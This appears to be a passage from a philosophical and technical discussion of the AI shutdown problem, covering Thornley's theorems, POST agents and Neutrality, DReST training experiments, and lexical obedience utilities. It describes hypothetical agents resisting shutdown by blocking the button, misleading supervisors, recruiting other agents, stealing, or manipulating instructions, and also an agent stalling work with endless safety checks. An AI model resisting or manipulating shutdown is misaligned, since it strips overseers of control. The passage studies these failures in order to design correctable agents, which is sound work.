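Thornley's First Theorem (2024) concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. As before, the probability of a press is *g* if the agent leaves the button alone, *f* if it tries to prevent a press and *h* if it tries to cause one, with *f* < *g* < *h*. The agent's choice affects nothing else.

The agent ranks lotteries over trajectories. A lottery gives each trajectory a probability, and these probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which the theorem takes as given. There are six conditions:

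- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts which lottery it would choose or get at the next step, for each action and each situation that might follow, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each present action gives.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.
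- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, it weakly prefers *X* to *Z*.
- Better Chances: for any probabilities *p* > *q*, the agent prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Y* to *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Y*.

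For each action, let *U* be the lottery the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and *P* the lottery it expects if someone presses it. The theorem states that an agent meeting all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers some *U* to the corresponding *P*, and to cause one if it prefers some *P* to the corresponding *U*.

In the main step of the proof, Backward Induction implies that trying to prevent a press gives *fP* + (1 − *f*)*U*, and leaving the button alone gives *gP* + (1 − *g*)*U*. Since *f* is lower than *g*, the first lottery gives *U* a better chance. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers *U* to *P* must prefer the first lottery. *U* is not quite the same after each action, because a trajectory includes the attempt to interfere, but the two indifference conditions allow us to ignore that difference.

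Suppose the parcel robot follows Steady and can interfere after an hour without losing any parcels, with *f*, *g* and *h* equal to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Then *P* is D10 and *U* is O20. If the robot values only parcels, preventing a press is worth 19, leaving the button alone 15 and causing a press 11. If it also values shutdown at *c* = 16, D10 is worth 26 and the three options are worth 20.6, 23 and 25.4, so the robot tries to cause a press.

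### A certain trajectory is not a constant act

"O20 for certain" is a lottery that gives O20 a probability of 1. It describes the prospects of a robot that is sure nobody will stop it. The lottery resembles one of the constant acts that model A lacks, but unlike a constant act, it has no column for "button pressed", so nothing in it contradicts a press.

Replacing acts with lotteries removes the other contradictions in the same way. If the probability of a press is 1/2, then "D14 if pressed, O30 if not" and "O30 if pressed, D14 if not" yield the same lottery, an even chance of D14 and O30. That lottery is coherent, even though only the first act is.

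Thornley's framework makes a different assumption about richness from model A. In model A, a robot that assigns probability 1/2 to a press can only get lotteries in which the D consequences have a total probability of 1/2. Thornley's conditions apply to lotteries with any chance of shutdown from 0 to 1. The robot may be certain that it will never face most of these lotteries, so Bolker's objection still applies, but the foreman could use his urns to offer many of them.

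These additional lotteries determine whether the robot prefers *U* to *P*, and therefore what it will do. If the robot prefers O20 to D10, then *c* is below 10, but an engineer can't infer anything about *c* from how the robot ranks the coherent acts of model A. An engineer who knows only that ranking can apply the First Theorem, but can't tell whether the robot will try to prevent a press or cause one. The engineer doesn't need to know the robot's probabilities to apply the theorem, because the proof uses only their order. The theorem can't be used to recover those probabilities, since it assumes that the robot already has them.

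### What a request changes

Thorstad objects that the theorem does not describe an agent that someone has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer running to stopping, but prefer stopping once a person asks it to.

He therefore adds an earlier step, at which a person may request shutdown. The request could change the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly. Suppose the supervisor's request convinces the robot that there is a 60% chance that a jam in the second hour will destroy all the parcels. Running on is then worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 to a robot that values only parcels, and D10 is worth 10, so the robot will try to cause a press. We therefore can't assume that most agents would prefer *U* to *P* after a request. This is consistent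 with the First Theorem, which starts from whatever the agent prefers at the time.

The request might also matter for its own sake, since an agent that respects people's preferences would care whether it had defied one. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but doubted that such an aversion would be general or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block one button might still build a decoy, mislead the person who wants to press the button, or get another agent to block it. Thorstad replies that we need to train this aversion only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Removing contradictory acts from the theory would not settle their disagreement about what trained agents will care about.

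### Completeness and patience

The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. If such an agent has no preference between *X* and *Y*, anything better than *X* is also better than *Y*, and anything worse than *X* is also worse than *Y*.

Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long one, so the agent can lack a preference in at most six pairs and must have one in at least 30. The parcel robot with *c* = 16 has nine short-long pairs, and two of them are ties, D4 with O20 and D14 with O30.

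In Savage's framework, we could excuse the robot from ranking functions that describe something impossible. But here, "shut down with ten parcels sorted" and "kept running with twenty sorted" are both possible trajectories, so a robot that can't compare them has incomplete preferences.

The Third Theorem concerns patience, a willingness to accept less now in return for more later. It drops the assumption that the agent loses nothing by interfering. It keeps the Second Theorem's three conditions and also requires the agent to be indifferent between trajectories that match in when the button is pressed and in how far the agent achieves its goals at each step.

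The robot's plans illustrate the argument. Late start sorts 4 parcels in the first hour and 26 in the second, Steady sorts 10 and 10, and Front-load sorts 14 and 4. A patient robot that runs for two hours prefers the first result to the second and the second to the third. Now compare O20, the result of following Steady for two hours, with D10, the result of stopping after one:

- If the robot prefers O20 to D10, it also prefers O30 to D10. It would sort six fewer parcels in the first hour to avoid shutdown.
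- If it prefers D10 to O20, it also prefers D10 to O18. It would sort four fewer parcels in the first hour to get itself shut down.
- If it is indifferent, both preferences follow.

By Completeness, one of these must be true. The formal theorem uses an equal sacrifice in each direction, but the reasoning is the same. More patient agents will give up more. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent gives up 50 facts at the first step to prevent shutdown at the second, when it can discover 101.

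The theorem shows only that the agent prefers one trajectory to another. Thornley infers from this that useful agents will often spend time or energy influencing the button, but they would also need an opportunity to do so.

### POST and Neutrality

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to violate Completeness. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, and none between trajectories of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers *X* to *Y* if it would always choose *X* over *Y*, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

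A parcel robot that satisfies POST always chooses D14 over D4, but chooses at random between O30 and either of them. Adding parcels to O30 would never make the robot reliably choose it. People show a milder version of this if they lack a preference between pistachio and mint ice cream and still lack one when the mint has chocolate chips.

One worry is that someone could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades until it pays for something it could have had for free. The agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but his proposal requires only that a designer can build an agent that does it.

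POST suits model A well. Savage's method requires comparisons between six constant acts, which form 15 pairs. Nine combine a D consequence with an O consequence, and POST leaves those unranked anyway. In each of the other six, both consequences have the same running time, so we can replace the pair with two coherent acts that differ in only one state.

The argument from POST to shutdownable behaviour has three steps. The first extends POST to lotteries. Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to the same set of running times, even if the probabilities differ. Together with three further conditions, which Thornley expects competent agents to meet, POST implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

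The second step adds a principle called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, or ILPACS. Suppose an ice-cream shop gives you a free flavour chosen by a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours. You would not pay the assistant a dollar to bias the wheel. In general, let

X = p₁X₁ + … + pₙXₙ and Y = q₁Y₁ + … + qₙYₙ,

where every probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent has no preference among the Xᵢ, weakly prefers each Xᵢ to the corresponding Yᵢ and strictly prefers at least one, then it prefers *X* to *Y*.

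The last step divides each lottery by trajectory length, so that Xᵢ is what *X* gives if the trajectory has the *i*th possible length. The agent has no preference among the Xᵢ, because they have different lengths. ILPACS then implies Neutrality, the principle that the agent reliably chooses *X* over *Y* if the two lotteries are same-length and *X* is at least as good as *Y* given every length and better given some length.

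Suppose the robot is following Steady and could make a press less likely by giving up one parcel.

| Option | If it stops after one hour | If it runs for two hours | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | D10 (probability 0.5) | O20 (probability 0.5) | 15 |
| Try to prevent a press | D9 (probability 0.1) | O19 (probability 0.9) | 18 |

A robot that maximised the expected number of parcels would try to prevent the press. A neutral robot leaves the button alone, because it then has one more parcel whichever length occurs. The same dominance reasoning misled the modeller who kept "pressed" as a state even though the robot could block the button. Thornley considers this objection and answers that the reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes that their choice makes more or less likely. For example, a car owner should pay a shady character for protection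 if they prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. The POST robot has no preference between O19 and D10.

Thornley extends the result to choices among several options by assuming that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. Under this assumption, the agent never resists shutdown when leaving the button alone would be at least as good as resisting given every length and better given some length. He thinks this condition nearly always holds, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. One exception is an agent that happens to build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button, but having several buttons in different places would make such accidents unlikely to matter.

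ILPACS is the least secure step. Thornley argues, among other things, that training will produce it. If a trained agent chooses at random between two results, the user probably doesn't mind which one occurs, so training will discourage the agent from giving anything up to influence the choice. This argument works for two identical cups of coffee, but less well for running times, because the designer makes the robot choose at random between D4 and O30 even though its owner would much rather have thirty parcels. Ordinary training for usefulness could then reward the robot for giving something up to make O30 more likely, so the designer would have to check for ILPACS separately.

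### Utilities without a probability of shutdown

Neutrality does not settle the choice between Late start and Front-load, since Late start is better if the robot runs for two hours and worse if it stops after one. For such cases Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, which tells the agent to choose the same-length lottery with the highest total

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ).

Each length has its own utility function, and the probabilities of the lengths do not appear. The derivation assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any one length satisfy the usual expected utility axioms. It also assumes Transitivity and a weak form of independence.

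Thornley uses Frank Ramsey's method to put trajectories of two different lengths on a common scale. The step from *Y* to *X* at one length is as large as the step from *Y′* to *X′* at the other exactly when the agent is indifferent between an even chance of *X* and *Y′* and an even chance of *Y* and *X′*. Each lottery includes one trajectory of each length, so the method doesn't require comparing a short trajectory directly with a long one.

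We can still add any constant to all the utilities for one length without changing a choice between same-length lotteries, as with the scores for model A. Neutrality+ uses neither *c* nor the robot's probability for a press, so it doesn't need the missing acts that Savage's method requires.

If a parcel counts equally at both lengths, Late start scores 4 + 30 = 34, Front-load 32 and Steady 30. The robot chooses Late start even if the supervisor announces an 80% chance of a press, whereas the 0.5 robot switched to Front-load in that case. If a designer made each parcel count four times as much after a press, the robot would act as if a press had a probability of 0.8. Front-load would then win with 74, against 60 for Steady and 46 for Late start, but the robot would still choose Front-load if the supervisor promised not to press. The designer has to choose the weights in advance, and new information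 about the chance of a press doesn't change them.

### When an act changes the running time

In model A, "the robot runs for two hours" and "the supervisor does not press" are the same event under every plan. If the robot can influence the button, the states in which it runs for two hours depend on what it does. In the table of what would happen under each option, leaving the button alone gives a two-hour run in two of the four states, and trying to prevent a press gives a two-hour run in three of the four. Neutrality therefore compares averages over different sets of states.

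An agent can exploit this difference. In a case that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, an agent is certain to make $2, and then a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the agent runs for another step and makes nothing more. If it lands tails, there is an 80% chance that the agent is shut down before that step, but otherwise it makes another $3. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only if the coin lands tails, which would reduce the chance of shutdown in that case to 20%.

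| | Average if stopped early | Average if not stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | $2 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | $2 | $3.33 |

If the robot costs nothing, Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The agent's expected earnings rise from $2.30 to $3.20, but only because shutdown after tails becomes less likely. A neutral agent is supposed to ignore gains of that kind. Here, however, the robot also raises average earnings in long runs, because more of them now follow tails and bring in the extra $3.

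Thornley accepts that this is a drawback but expects it to cause little trouble. The agent has to commit itself before the coin lands, because afterwards resisting would no longer benefit it. Making that commitment would use resources, and if it used too many, it would not be worthwhile. He gives a similar answer for an agent that treats surviving a struggle over the button as evidence of its own power, and so expects more from long runs after resisting. Surviving after hardly resisting would be even stronger evidence, so such an agent would put little effort into resistance.

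In Model B, blocking always works, which raises another difficulty. Block with Late start is certain to give a two-hour run, whereas Late start alone may end after one hour. The options are not same-length, so the robot has no preference between them and sometimes blocks the button. If blocking failed even once in a thousand attempts, both options would include both lengths, and the robot would reliably leave the button alone.

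Thornley argues that competent agents will always give every length a probability above zero. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never learn that it was wrong, and would bet everything it had against that length in return for nothing. This is a good argument against certainty. But the agent's good behaviour then depends on it never rounding a tiny probability down to zero, and an engineer would have to check that it doesn't.

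### Training results and the cost of neutrality

Researchers have trained simple agents to randomise between trajectory lengths. Cullen and colleagues published the latest of these experiments in 2026, and Thorstad describes their method. An agent moves around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The DReST reward function gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which encourages it to vary their length.

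Cullen and colleagues measured how evenly the agent spread its choices over the possible lengths *l*:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l).

With two lengths, this measure is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one length 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also measured Usefulness, the coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

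This score has the same name as Thornley's condition, but it measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths. POST requires that choice to be random. Whether the agent would give up coins to change the probability of shutdown also depends on ILPACS.

Thorstad argues that such agents give up too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins. An agent trained with DReST randomises between a short run and a long one. It still gets the maximum score for Usefulness, because it collects as many coins as it can in a run of the length it chose. If we added a thousand coins that it could reach only in a long run, it would still choose the short run about half the time. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that Usefulness differs from what people normally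 mean by the word.

A deployed agent would not randomise in this way if Thornley is right that it will always face same-length lotteries. It would lose out in another way, because a neutral agent would not give up a single coin to raise the chance of a long run from 1% to 99%, however much it could do in the extra time.

Thornley described a related problem in 2025. An agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if nobody shuts it down. Stealing makes shutdown 99% likely and working makes it 1% likely. The neutral agent steals, because it then has an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, since it won't resist. That answer is reasonable for mistakes that people can notice and reverse, but it doesn't recover the $100.

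The loss is smaller than it might seem, because length counts only the time until a shutdown signal. Thornley considers a robot that can cross a busy road immediately, with a 50% chance of being hit, or wait one step. The signal will arrive at the fifth step either way. Crossing immediately yields 4 or nothing, for an expected utility of 2. Waiting has an expected utility of 3, so the neutral robot waits. The parcel robot could also look after its battery, provided that its designer doesn't count a flat battery as a shutdown.

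### Pairing each act with an instruction

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, start from the preferences of the person the robot serves. The robot learns her preferences from her choices and then acts for her. Acts are functions from states to outcomes, as in Savage's theory, but the set of acts doesn't have to include every such function. In their example, a shop employee dealing with a complaint has three acts: refund the customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back and inspect it.

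The robot estimates a utility for whole acts directly, without dividing it into probabilities and utilities of outcomes. It therefore doesn't need constant acts or the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. The estimated function could assign a number to a contradictory act, but this would be harmless as long as nobody used that number to infer what the person wants.

For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues pair each act with a shutdown instruction. They first assume mutual preferential independence: the person's preferences between acts do not depend on the instruction, and her preferences about the instruction do not depend on the act. The utility of a pair is then a sum,

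U(act, instruction) = v(act) + w(instruction).

Independence concerns two acts under one instruction and the same two acts under another, so we can test it fully only if all four pairings make sense. If the parcel robot's acts describe results such as O30, pairing O30 with a shutdown after one hour is contradictory. If they are plans such as Late start, every pairing is coherent, but independence fails because a supervisor who wants parcels ranks Late start last if the robot will stop after an hour and first if it won't. Both problems disappear if acts describe only the number of parcels, since she prefers more parcels whether or not the robot will stop after an hour.

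This dilemma hardly affects Benavoli and colleagues' proposal, because they use independence only to show what goes wrong when *w* is fixed. Shutdown then always adds or subtracts the same amount, and they use this to recover Thornley's result that the robot can't be both shutdownable and useful. They conclude that the supervisor's preference must depend on her instruction. She prefers the robot to stop if she tells it to shut down, and to keep running if she tells it to carry on.

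This reversal violates Savage's P3, since "the robot stops" is better than "the robot runs on" under one instruction and worse under the other. We could restore a stable ranking by using fuller consequences, such as "stopped when told to stop". But the constant act for that consequence would assign it to every state, including those in which she tells the robot to carry on, where it is impossible.

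Benavoli and colleagues then give obedience lexical priority, so the robot considers parcels only when choosing between equally obedient options. If evading a supervisor's instruction to stop carried a penalty of 100 parcels, the robot would evade it whenever doing so gained more than 100. With lexical priority, no number of parcels would lead the robot to evade the instruction. Such utilities are non-Archimedean, meaning that some differences are infinitely larger than others. Lexical priority could also place a developer's instructions above a user's.

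Such preferences break Savage's P6, because even the slightest chance of defying an instruction outweighs any number of parcels. Savage's theorem therefore wouldn't cover this robot even in model B, where every function is coherent. Thornley's First Theorem has no continuity condition, so lexical priority alone doesn't exempt the robot from it. The robot could escape that theorem by caring about interference itself, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. So the designer has to decide whether the top priority covers interference as well as obedience. If it covers only obedience, the robot could persuade the supervisor to say "carry on", obey her perfectly and sort thirty parcels.

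Benavoli and colleagues also warn against forcing people to choose between options they can't compare. People may then choose differently on different occasions, and a robot that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for error. An engineer who tests a POST robot could make the same mistake. If the robot sometimes chooses D14 and sometimes O30, it may consider them almost equally good and make occasional errors, or it may have no preference between lengths. Adding parcels to O30 helps to distinguish these explanations. In the error model that Benavoli and colleagues use, a large enough improvement makes the robot almost certain to choose O30, whereas a POST robot continues to choose at random.

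Lexical priority could also make a robot less useful when it is unsure whether it will obey. Suppose it ranks its options by the chance that it will obey and considers parcels only to break ties. If checking the button's wiring raises that chance from 99.9% to 99.91%, the robot will check the wiring before it sorts any parcels. If each further check raises the chance slightly, it will spend the whole shift checking.
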